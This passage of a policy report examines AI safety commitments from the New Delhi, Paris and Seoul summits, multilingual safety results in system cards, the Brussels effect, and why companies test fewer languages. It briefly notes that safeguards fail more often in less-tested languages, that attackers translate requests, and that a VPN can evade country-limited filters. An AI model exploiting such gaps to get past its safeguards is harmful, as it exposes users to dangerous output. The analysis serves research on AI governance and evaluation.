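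Of the two promises, only the one to publish data on AI use has a deadline, which is the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress on both through the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which companies voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks.

OpenAI has since published the kind of data the first promise calls for, including the figures on which languages ChatGPT's users write in. Work related to the second promise has mostly concerned usefulness and local knowledge. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic was developing evaluations for India with Karya, which collects language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which makes tools for courts. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released IndQA, which has 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects such as food, history, law and religion. IndQA measures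 whether a model understands Indian culture and doesn't test whether it refuses dangerous requests.

Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project came closer to testing safety with Samiksha, an evaluation suite. Bhatia and colleagues report that they developed it with India's community health workers, who know which terms people use, how long an answer they want, and what makes health information hard for them to get. Their questions are much more likely than translated American exam questions to expose bad advice about a feverish baby.

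### Paris: a promise to disclose known risks

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

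The signatories of this safety declaration will develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, focusing on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They describe the risks as "inherently global" and want evaluation methods to be accessible to countries in different regions, but they don't promise to test in any of those countries' languages. Sierra Leone, the only African signatory, may get a say in the framework, but no company has promised to test its model in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language.

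Governments also recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This is an unusually direct reference to victims abroad, but it concerns future laws and wouldn't cover harm to one person, such as a woman in Nairobi who got bad advice about a malaria drug.

Developers promise to disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks". If a company has found that its safeguards fail 20% of the time in Hausa, this promise arguably requires it to publish that rate, but a company that has never tested Hausa has no rate to publish. The promise would be fairer to companies that test widely, and more useful to users, if companies also had to list the languages they had not tested.

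The signatories have promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format, but they have not yet specified the format. A row for each language would make it easy to see gaps that a single safety score would hide.

### What the safety frameworks cover

The frameworks that companies published after Seoul determine which dangers they test for most thoroughly. Companies revise them often, and the 2025 versions covered the following risks.

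| Developer | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; manipulation; loss of control |

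None of the five developers set a threshold by language or region. OpenAI's framework covered "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deaths in Kenya count the same as deaths in Ohio under that definition, but economic damage in poorer countries is less likely to reach the dollar threshold. California's property threshold has the same effect.

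A company whose framework has no rule about languages may still test in many of them, because attackers can translate their requests. In early 2025, Anthropic described training filters against chemical weapons requests partly on examples it had machine-translated into other languages. These frameworks give companies no similar reason to check advice about infant fever in other languages.

### What the system cards report

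Providers report their tests in system cards, documents they publish when they release a model (Google calls them model cards). These often include multilingual results from both general ability tests, such as exam questions in Swahili, and safety tests, such as harmful requests in Swahili. The two are easy to confuse. A high score on an ability test shows that a model understands the language well enough to be useful, including to an attacker, but does not show that it refuses harmful requests.

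The table compares three cards and the safety report that accompanied DeepSeek's R1 model, all published between August 2025 and February 2026. All four developers have released newer models since.

| Model | General ability | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | More than a dozen languages, with a score for each | Results by subject, not by language |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | About 100 languages, with one average | Several unnamed languages, with one figure |
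| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 14 languages, with one average | A small group of major languages, with a result for each |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly English and Chinese | 50 languages, with a score for each |

OpenAI reported general ability results for languages including Swahili and Yoruba, using questions prepared by professional translators. It also reported refusal results for subjects such as hate, self-harm and sexual content involving minors, but these didn't show whether GPT-5 was less safe in Yoruba than in English.

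Google reported that the rate of policy violations in its multilingual safety test was 0.2% higher for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and described the increase as not egregious. Without the older model's rate, a reader can't tell whether an increase of 0.2 percentage points was, say, from 1% to 1.2% or from 15% to 15.2%. A reader also can't tell whether results worsened in any one language. For general ability, Google reported an average of 93.4% on a test of everyday reasoning in about 100 languages, so it evidently could run a test in that many languages.

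Anthropic published results for harmful and harmless requests in individual languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Russian. Readers can check whether a model that looks safe in Hindi is simply refusing more harmless requests too. But the languages were all major ones, so the results are little help to someone who writes in Hausa or Burmese.

DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, reported the widest test of the four. Its researchers translated a set of safety questions from Chinese and English into 50 languages, in full for the most widely spoken ones and in part for the others, for a total of 9,330 questions. On average, R1 gave safe answers to 74.2% of them without filters and 85.9% with the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

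This gap matters for unrepresented markets because DeepSeek publishes R1's weights. A clinic in Malawi that ran the downloaded model on its own computer would get the 74.2% version unless it added its own filters.

The results for individual languages are also less precise than they look. The test averaged 9,330 ÷ 50 ≈ 187 questions per language. For a language with a true score of 74%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

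1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 187) ≈ 6 percentage points,

and it is larger for languages with fewer questions. A difference of five points between Lao and Khmer could therefore be chance. Still, a sample of that size would reveal a severe failure in one language. The questions were translations, so they could also miss dangers specific to a place.

For child safety, OpenAI gave a score for sexual content involving minors, and Google stated that Gemini 3 Pro met its internal thresholds. Neither company broke the result down by language. Tests of dangerous abilities mostly use technical problems written in English, for example about growing viruses or breaking into a network. These tests measure the most help a model could give and don't show whether its safeguards work in a language such as Zulu.

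OpenAI had done more specific work on African languages before GPT-5. For its GPT-4o system card in 2024, it worked with outside researchers to test the model in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. One test used translated questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, including some about health. This test is closer to the case of the feverish baby than an ordinary exam is, but it included no requests that the model should refuse.

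According to the same card, more than 100 outside red-teamers spoke 45 languages between them, but this doesn't show which languages they used in testing. A Portuguese speaker may have attacked the model only in English. The card also did not give failure rates for the 45 languages.

Outside researchers such as Lee and colleagues have sometimes published more detail than the companies. Companies may well run many tests they don't publish, so a missing result doesn't prove that nobody tested the language, though a regulator in Dhaka can't use unpublished results.

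### Flexibility or independent tests?

The New Delhi companies kept the freedom to choose their own methods, for good reasons. Developers may train on a public test, as may have happened with MultiJail, and its results then become less useful. A fixed list of languages would direct money to those languages, even if a company's own data showed more dangerous use in another. A table of the languages in which safeguards against biological weapons fail would help an attacker. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information for reasons like these or to protect commercial secrets.

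Bhatia and colleagues welcome the New Delhi commitments but fear they will become a box-checking exercise. They want local experts and speakers to help design the tests and to run some themselves. They note that a health test translated from English might barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. They also cite a Microsoft Research survey in which many languages with millions of speakers appeared in only one benchmark. So a company that relies on existing tests will have few to choose from in those languages.

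Bhatia and colleagues also want evaluators to be independent of companies. Some companies already give researchers special access, but the companies choose who gets it. Bhatia and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith testing, like that which some software companies give people who look for security flaws. They also want companies that test their own models to regularly publish detailed results and tell the communities that helped them what they have fixed.

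More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with related demands about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They want evaluators to control what they publish, and they don't want any company to own the evaluators or make their payment depend on the findings. They also want companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise. One of these could be an organisation that knows West African languages, but a company could also meet the condition with organisations that specialise in biology, hacking and economics and all test in English.

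The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The companies' reasons support flexibility in how to test, and a few support secrecy about particular weapons. They don't justify withholding which languages a company tested for ordinary harms, how many requests it used, or how often the model failed or refused harmless questions. A company can publish this information without revealing any test questions. Independent testers would still need to check the results, because a company could choose easy questions.

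### When a promise has legal force

None of the three sets of commitments carries a penalty or gives users a right to sue, and companies that break them mostly face criticism. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

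Other laws can give a voluntary promise some force. In the United States, the FTC could treat a false claim about testing as deception. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive sets out when breaking a code of conduct misleads consumers. The promise must be verifiable and firm rather than aspirational, and the company must have told customers that it is bound by the code. The company's conduct must also be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy or use.

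A promise to publish a safety framework by a certain date is firm and easy to verify, though few people choose a chatbot because of it. A promise to "strengthen" multilingual evaluations is weaker, since almost any new test would fulfill it. The directive would be easiest to enforce against a specific statement, such as "we tested our health advice in Swahili", if it were false and the company used it to attract customers. But the directive protects consumers in the EU, so it would help Swahili speakers there more than those in Kenya.

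India could fine a company up to 1 million rupees (a little over $10,000) for a first offence under its consumer law on misleading advertisements. It would have to show that the company had advertised something false, and a speech at a summit is probably not an advertisement.

A buyer can get a firmer promise by putting it in a contract. If Kenya's health ministry bought a chatbot for its clinics, it could require the supplier to test the chatbot on 300 Swahili questions written by Kenyan nurses, publish the failure rate, and repeat the test after every update. The ministry could sue or stop paying if the supplier didn't comply. People who use the free version of the same model on their own phones have no such contract, although they would benefit if the supplier corrected the failures in the model itself.

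## When does a rule for one market make products safer elsewhere?

Many companies sell one version of a product everywhere because making two would cost more. If a large market tightens its rules, people in other countries can get a safer product even if their own governments do nothing. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article because companies had adopted EU rules on chemicals, food and other goods well beyond Europe.

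The Brussels effect is *de facto* when companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require them, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rules into their own laws. A de facto effect can lead to a de jure one, because a multinational that already follows EU rules everywhere has a reason to ask its home government to impose them on local competitors. However, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, knew of only one EU scheme, on environmental management, that had demonstrably spread this way.

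Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes EU law that other legislatures copy from EU law that directly binds companies abroad. A Chinese developer that evaluates its model because it sells the model in France is obeying EU law. That law can also directly protect people outside Europe. Gauci's *The Softer Brussels Effect* gives the example of a bank in Milan that uses AI to score borrowers in Latin America. The AI Act binds the bank because it is in the EU, wherever the borrowers live. A de facto Brussels effect, by contrast, depends on what companies do when no law requires it.

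### Bradford's five conditions

- **Market size.** The market must be large enough that companies won't leave it to avoid the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more in 2022.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator needs the expertise to write a workable rule and the staff to enforce it.
- **Strict rules.** If another market has a stricter rule, companies will design their products for that market instead.
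- **Inelastic targets.** The people or products under the rule can't easily move out of its reach. A hedge fund can move its money to avoid a financial rule, but few people in France would emigrate to use a less restricted chatbot.
- **Non-divisibility.** It must be cheaper to apply the rule everywhere than to separate the regulated market from the rest. Gmeiner (2026), in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, stresses that this is a matter of cost. A company could build a separate model for Europe, but one model for everyone may be much cheaper.

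A company can also withhold the product from the regulated market, which doesn't make it safer elsewhere. Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, and its licence for the models that could read images gave no rights to companies based in the EU.

### The company's choice as an inequality

Suppose a company has decided to stay in Europe and has already developed a safety measure for its European users. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profit it would make abroad with and without the measure. In a simplified form, let *R*₁ and *V*₁ be its revenue and running costs abroad if it sells the European version there, and let *R*₂ and *V*₂ be the same figures for a version without the measure. If keeping two versions costs *D*, the company will sell the European version everywhere when

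*R*₁ − *V*₁ > *R*₂ − *V*₂ − *D*.

Writing *B* for *R*₁ − *R*₂ and *E* for *V*₁ − *V*₂, this becomes

*D* + *B* > *E*.

- *D*, the **cost of keeping two versions**, includes building, testing and updating the second one, and working out which users European law covers.
- *B*, the **benefit abroad**, is the extra revenue from customers who prefer the safer version or trust the company more. It can also include lawsuits and scandals avoided. If the measure makes the product less useful, for example through over-refusal, *B* can be negative.
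- *E*, the **extra cost of extending the measure**, covers whatever grows with the number of users, such as computing or staff.

The cost of developing the measure doesn't affect whether the company extends it to other markets, because the company has already paid that cost to stay in Europe. A measure that was expensive to develop can therefore still spread if it is cheap to extend.

Two examples with invented figures show when the company would extend a measure beyond Europe. In the first, it has trained its model to refuse more reliably. Maintaining a second set of weights without that training would cost $15 million a year. Using the trained model everywhere would bring a benefit abroad of $1 million and cost $2 million in computing, because its answers are slightly longer. Since 15 + 1 is greater than 2, the company extends the measure. In the second, it has hired people to review conversations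 about self-harm. Limiting the reviews to Europe costs only $0.5 million. Extending them would bring a benefit abroad of $1 million and cost $12 million for additional reviewers. Since 0.5 + 1 is less than 12, the company keeps the reviews in Europe only.

*B* includes only what the company gains. If the reviews would prevent a hundred suicides in Brazil, that would affect the company's decision only through sales, reputation or legal liability.

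Political pressure at home can also raise *E*. Gmeiner argues that when American companies apply EU rules to Americans, the effects on speech could create pressure for Congress to act. In August 2025 the FTC chairman warned large American technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws could be illegal. Users in Kenya have no similar agency to object on their behalf, so a company could apply a rule in Europe and Africa but not in the United States.

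### Which safety measures spread?

| Measure | Cost of keeping two versions | Extra cost of extending it | Does it tend to spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep changes to the weights | High | Low | Yes |
| Security of the weights | A weaker version would defeat the purpose | Low | Yes, unless the weights are public |
| Input and output filters | Low | Some computing for each request | Depends on the danger |
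| Published reports | Low | Almost none | Yes, but not the confidential parts |
| Blocking a feature by country | Very low | Lost revenue | Often not |
| Tests in a given language | None | Questions and graders for each new language | No, but the resulting fixes can |

Siegmann and Anderljung call the point where a product splits into two versions a fork. An early fork is expensive. For example, if a rule changed which texts a model may learn from in its first round of training, a company that wanted an unregulated version would have to repeat that training. Similarly, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers only products sold in the EU, but Gauci thinks that once a manufacturer has designed a router to receive long-term security updates, it will probably use the design elsewhere.

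Making separate versions of a model costs a company less if the versions split late in training. Refusal training comes near the end, so a company could give it to one copy of the model and not another, although it would then have to test and update both. Small adjustments are even easier to separate. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that improves safety by changing about 3% of a model's parameters, which might let a company store the changed parameters separately and use them only in some countries. Methods that make safety less expensive may therefore also make it easier to limit to certain markets.

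A rule that requires a company to protect its model's weights from theft can also make people in other markets safer. Every copy of the weights contains the same secrets, so a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. If a company guards its servers in Dublin but not those in Singapore, the weights can still be stolen from Singapore. Securing every copy helps protect anyone a thief might use the model to attack, but it doesn't improve the model's answers.

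A company can usually tell a user's country from their internet address and apply a filter only there. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a good-faith check like this to satisfy the law in most cases. It works less well against deliberate misuse, because someone in Lyon who wants help with a pathogen can use a virtual private network to appear to be in Lagos. A Europe-only filter would therefore arguably fall short of the robust safeguards that the Code of Practice requires. This gives companies a reason to apply filters against weapons worldwide, but not filters that block material illegal only in Germany.

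Anyone in the world can read a public safety report, but under the Code the full reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. A regulator in Dhaka could read the summary but would need the company's cooperation to see the rest. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) says companies can write their reports for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can also interpret and accept.

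A company can switch off a feature in one country with little more than a change of settings. Tesla once used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driving system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. X later blocked some of Grok's images only where they were illegal.

A company that tests its model in Polish has little financial reason to test it in Hausa too. It would have to pay for a new test that would probably bring in little revenue, and skipping that test doesn't leave it with two versions of the model to maintain. Hausa speakers can still benefit from the Polish test if the company fixes the fault it finds in the weights that all users share.

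Siegmann and Anderljung suggest another reason a discovery in Europe could help people elsewhere. Once a company knows about a fault, an American court might conclude that it had good reason to expect the same fault in other markets. But they also speculate that this risk could lead some companies to separate their European product and safety staff, so that faults found in Europe would not count as knowledge about their other products.

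*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a dispute that these differences help to settle. Christoph argues that AI compliance is easier to divide between markets than data protection. To comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and had little reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. AI companies can offer the same model everywhere while giving Europeans better documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that separate models for each market would cost too much.

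Both arguments assume that a company uses the same weights in every market. A rule that makes the company change those weights therefore improves the model for everyone. If the company can comply with paperwork alone, nobody gets a safer model, including Europeans. Christoph also allows for this, except for the most advanced models, which the rules may eventually require companies to change.

### Languages that Europe shares with other regions

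A test for European users can help people far away if they speak the same language. If a provider finds that its model gives dangerous advice in Portuguese and retrains it for the ten million people in Portugal, more than 200 million Brazilians could also benefit at no extra cost. Other languages of the EU are widely spoken elsewhere too. Mexico alone has more than twice as many people as Spain, Africa has more French speakers than Europe, and English is an official language of Nigeria, Kenya and India as well as Ireland and Malta.

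This is probably the largest benefit that language testing for Europe brings to unrepresented markets, but it depends on which languages providers choose to test, because the AI Act doesn't require tests in Portuguese or any other language. It also doesn't help people who speak none of the four languages well. Many Mozambicans, especially in the countryside, speak little Portuguese.

Words also vary within a language. People in Spain call a common painkiller *paracetamol*, while many Colombians call it *acetaminofén*. A parent in Bogotá might ask whether a child can take a cold syrup labeled *acetaminofén* with a tablet labeled *paracetamol*. If the model treats them as different drugs, the child could get a double dose. A Spanish-language safety test written in Madrid could miss this error because it might never use both names in the same question.

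Other dangers depend on where the user is, as with the British fever advice in Malawi. Retraining a model on questions written by doctors in Lisbon might make its advice about doses more careful, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to mention a malaria test to a mother in Maputo.

### Counting moderators in Maltese but not in Amharic

The EU's Digital Services Act requires any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people moderate its content in each official EU language, what qualifications and language skills those moderators have, and how accurate the platform's automated moderation is in each language. The Act therefore requires Meta to report on Facebook's moderation in Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not in Amharic, which has tens of millions, mostly in Ethiopia.

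Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Digital Services Act's disclosure rules might spread, provided that they didn't force companies to reveal something damaging. Reporting the number of moderators for one more language costs almost nothing, but the number for Amharic might be embarrassingly low, and publishing it would then do the company more harm than good. Hiring more moderators would cost far more than reporting the number. Siegmann and Anderljung note that companies need more moderators as they gain users, at least while software can't do the work. Companies also need moderators for each language, because a Maltese-language moderator can't help with a backlog of Amharic posts.

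An earlier EU measure shows that a rule can spread to places where companies lack the means to enforce it. In 2016, Facebook and other companies agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct against illegal hate speech, and according to Siegmann and Anderljung, they applied it worldwide. Five years later, Facebook's rules did not protect Meareg Amare in Ethiopia. At least one post attacking him broke those rules, but according to his son's lawsuit, Meta had too few moderators who understood Ethiopian languages.

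A chatbot can apply a rule in a conversation without waiting for a human moderator. But someone still has to check separately in each language, such as Amharic, whether it does so.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared and almost two years before the AI Act became law. They expected both a de facto and a de jure effect from parts of the Act. In June 2022, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* had predicted a more limited effect.

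Their most confident predictions concerned high-risk systems such as medical devices, whose makers tend to sell one product worldwide. Nobody can check these predictions yet, because the postponed duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that rules for general-purpose models would likely affect products elsewhere in some cases. This would depend on whether the final Act covered the models, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether companies had to create a separate version early in development to comply. The Act does cover the models, but much of the Code concerns evaluations, reports and safeguards that companies can add after the first round of training, so an early split may often be unnecessary. However, Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules on risk management and documentation to spread even without an early split, because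 a company pays most of the cost of such systems only once.

Even where companies have changed their behaviour, it is hard to know why. A company that publishes a safety framework for the whole world may be keeping its Seoul promise from 2024, following the EU's Code from 2025 or obeying California's law from 2026. The best comparison is with data protection. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58% of popular websites offered Americans two important GDPR rights, to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. That is a substantial share for a foreign law, but 42% did not offer both. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, says some American companies responded to later EU digital laws by changing only their services for Europe.

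The prediction that other governments would copy the AI Act has been less accurate so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, while Peru had already passed laws that echoed the Act. Canada's bill has since lapsed. South Korea and Vietnam now have their own AI laws, so governments are still interested in regulation.

In the most detailed study of what governments have adopted, Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that had no developer of the most advanced models as of July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and duties usually fell on the companies that use or sell AI locally. Governments have adopted much of the EU's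 vocabulary, but none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required a model developer to run evaluations, which is the duty that would matter most to people who depend on a foreign model.

### What 47% of companies means

In July 2026, the Thomson Reuters Foundation published an analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that cited the EU AI Act in their governance disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* describes the analysis as showing the Act's influence beyond Europe.

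The figure refers to a small part of the sample. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. The number of non-EU companies that cited it was therefore about

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96,

or roughly 3% of the sample. American companies made up 35% of these, which is about 34 companies. Without knowing how many companies in the sample were based outside the EU, one can't tell whether 47% is high. If 80% were, then non-EU companies were less likely than European ones to cite the Act.

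Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. But the same article explains that the Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so this can't be true of all of them. An American software company with customers in Germany may cite the law because it has to obey it.

A company that cites the EU AI Act may not comply with it, and compliance in Europe may not protect people elsewhere. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the dataset comes from public disclosures and companies' answers to a survey. Companies that cited the Act tended to have a clear AI strategy and board oversight. But only 12.4% of all companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. None of the reported figures shows whether products became safer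 for users outside Europe.

### How the Act reaches African companies

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, a study by Okoro and Radeljić (October 2026), finds four ways the Act can affect organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It may apply to them directly, a European customer may write the Act's requirements into a contract, or they may need evidence of good AI governance to win European business. Their own regulators, investors or parent companies may also start to ask questions.

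A company in Lagos that produces credit scores for a European lender may fall under the EU AI Act. A tool that detects fraud only within an African bank probably does not. The first company would have to protect European borrowers, and Nigerians benefit if it uses the same system for them. But the Act's rules on data may discourage that. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a high-risk system must take account of where people will use it. A company that adapts its system to borrowers in Germany may therefore need a separate one for Nigeria, where it need not apply the European safeguards.

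African organisations that buy AI from European suppliers are in a better position because they can ask for documentation the supplier already has to produce for Europe, which costs almost nothing to copy. Okoro and Radeljić warn that a supplier may still withhold information for commercial or security reasons. Their study relies on documents and hypothetical business cases, so it explains how the Act could change companies' behaviour but doesn't measure whether it has.

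### Should other countries want the effect?

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, worry that the AI Act will spread to other countries along with its faults. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which measures risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. This method works less well for fundamental rights than for a machine that might injure someone's hand, because some rights violations are hard to express as numbers and some build up from many small acts. For example, a hiring system that slightly disadvantages one ethnic group in each decision may never cause a severe incident. Countries that copy the Act could inherit this weakness, and international treaties modelled on it could make the weakness harder to fix.

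Almada and Radu's objection is weaker for many of the harms that concern users in unrepresented markets. Testers can count how often a chatbot recommends the wrong dose in Swahili and estimate the harm each mistake would do. Product safety law was made for such problems, but the Act doesn't apply this method to everyday advice from general-purpose models. Their objection is stronger for political manipulation and discrimination, where people in each country may disagree about what counts as harm. Almada adds in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* that the Act relies on EU institutions and reflects compromises specific to the EU, so other countries may find it hard to use even if they want to.

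ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". ITIF is an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology. It argues that poorer countries copy EU law to gain access to the European market, pay heavily to comply, and often don't get the access. Kenya, India, Brazil and South Africa all adopted privacy laws modelled on the GDPR, but when the paper came out in January 2026, none of them had the EU decision that lets personal data flow freely from Europe. Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South that had it.

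Some of ITIF's evidence for the cost is weak. ITIF cites a study in which restrictions on data reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018, so it can't explain most of that fall. ITIF's argument also concerns governments that copy EU law. When a company in San Francisco makes its model safer to satisfy the EU, a start-up in Nairobi that uses the model has no new paperwork. The start-up could still suffer if the model became more expensive or refused more harmless requests.

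ITIF is right that the EU gives little thought to how its laws affect countries that had no part in writing them. Schwab and colleagues' findings strengthen ITIF's point about costs. If a country copies AI rules that apply mainly to local users and sellers, its own companies pay for compliance while the foreign developer has no new duty to test the model.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that any one regulator should set the standard. Nobody yet knows which rules for AI work best, so he expects governments to try different ones, watch the results and copy what succeeds. He calls this experimentalism and thinks the Act suits it because many of its provisions leave room for revision. Crum places experimentalism and the Brussels effect at different points on a spectrum rather than treating them as opposites. A company can still extend a European safety measure worldwide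 while governments experiment.

A country without people to test models can't learn much from experimenting with its own rules, and may have little choice but to copy another country's. But where countries do have testers, Crum's approach suits language and local context better than a single European standard would. Kenyan nurses are more likely than officials in Brussels to know which questions about malaria a chatbot gets wrong. If the nurses found a dangerous error in the chatbot's Swahili answers and the provider corrected it in the model's weights, Swahili speakers in Stockholm would benefit too.

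## Why do companies test some languages less than others?

A company that adds a language to its safety tests pays for all the work, but most of the benefit goes to people who avoid a wrong or dangerous answer. The company gains only if a harm would have cost it something, such as a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers. If it cared only about profit, it would add a language when

*n* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

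Here *C* is the cost of testing the model in that language and fixing the faults, *n* is the number of harms this prevents, *p* is the chance that a harm costs the company anything, and *L* is the company's loss when it does. The formula doesn't include the victim's loss.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users who write in Danish and a million who write in Hausa. A Dane harmed by a wrong answer can probably find a lawyer, journalist or regulator to take up the case, while a Hausa speaker in northern Nigeria may never learn that the answer was wrong. The figures below are invented for illustration.

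| | Danish | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing and fixing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Harms prevented | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a harm costs the company anything | 20% | 1% |
| Company's loss when it does | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| **Company's expected saving** | **$1,000,000** | **$5,000** |
| Loss to each victim | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Benefit to users** | **$1,000,000** | **$1,000,000** |

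In both languages, the tests are worth five times as much to users as they cost the company. The company gains $800,000 by testing in Danish but loses $195,000 by testing in Hausa. Each Hausa harm costs it only $500 on average, so the Hausa tests would pay for themselves only if they prevented more than 400 harms, which would have cost the victims over $40 million. The company also doesn't know how many harms there are until it has tested.

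### How a law could change the result

Suppose Nigeria fined the company for every serious harm that came to light. With a 1% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $1.95 million per harm before the company had a financial reason to act, because

10 × 1% × ($50,000 + $1,950,000) = $200,000.

If hospitals began to report such cases and the chance rose to 20%, a fine of just over $50,000 would be enough. South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 would be too low either way.

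A regulator can enforce a duty to test even if nobody notices an injury, because it can ask for the results. Suppose the Hausa tests cost $50,000 and the fixes $150,000. If the regulator checked half of all companies and fined those without results $120,000, the expected fine for not testing would be $60,000, which is more than the tests cost. But the company could then file the results and fix nothing, since the fixes would still save it only $5,000. The law would also have to require it to reduce the risks.

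Public disclosure works only if somebody uses the information. Publishing a chatbot's high failure rate in Hausa might help doctors and journalists in Nigeria trace injuries to it. If that raised the chance of a cost to the company from 1% to 10%, and the cost itself to $250,000, preventing the injuries would save the company an expected $25,000. It would then have a financial reason to fix the model if the fix cost less than that.

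Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters contain a real comparison of this type, about scam advertisements. According to the Gulf Times, a November 2024 document put Meta's revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Checking every advertiser's identity would have reduced the scams, but Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals* reports that Meta expected this to cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. On annual revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8% is nearly $8 billion. Meta introduced the checks where the law required them, as in Taiwan and Singapore.

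In Japan, Meta feared that the government would require the checks too. Carrier Management (2025) describes how the company removed many scam ads but also tried to make the problem ads less "discoverable" for regulators. Disclosure can therefore lead a company to improve what outsiders see more than what users experience. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone disputed the claim about its strategy and said it was not company policy to act only when forced.

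The comparison with AI is imperfect. Meta earned money directly from the scam ads, whereas a chatbot company whose model gives a wrong dose in Hausa only saves the money it would have spent preventing the mistake.

### Users who bring in little money

Revenue matters because a company loses less when a user who pays little or nothing leaves after a bad answer. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada, and only about 5% of all users pay for a subscription, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. DT Next's *ChatGPT beats all competitors in revenue generation from users* reported in 2025 that India accounted for 13.7% of installations of the ChatGPT phone app and the United States for 10.3%, but the United States generated more than 38% of the app's revenue. Each American installation therefore brought in about five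 times as much as one elsewhere.

The difference can be larger when advertising pays for a service. The Decoder compares ChatGPT with Pinterest, an image-sharing site that earns $7.64 per American user and 21 cents per user in much of the rest of the world. In the example above, $200,000 of safety work for a million users comes to 20 cents each, which is less than 3% of what Pinterest earns from an American user but nearly all of what it earns from a user in those other countries. A company that kept its users for years could spread the cost over that time, though new versions of a model need new tests.

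### Few tests to choose from

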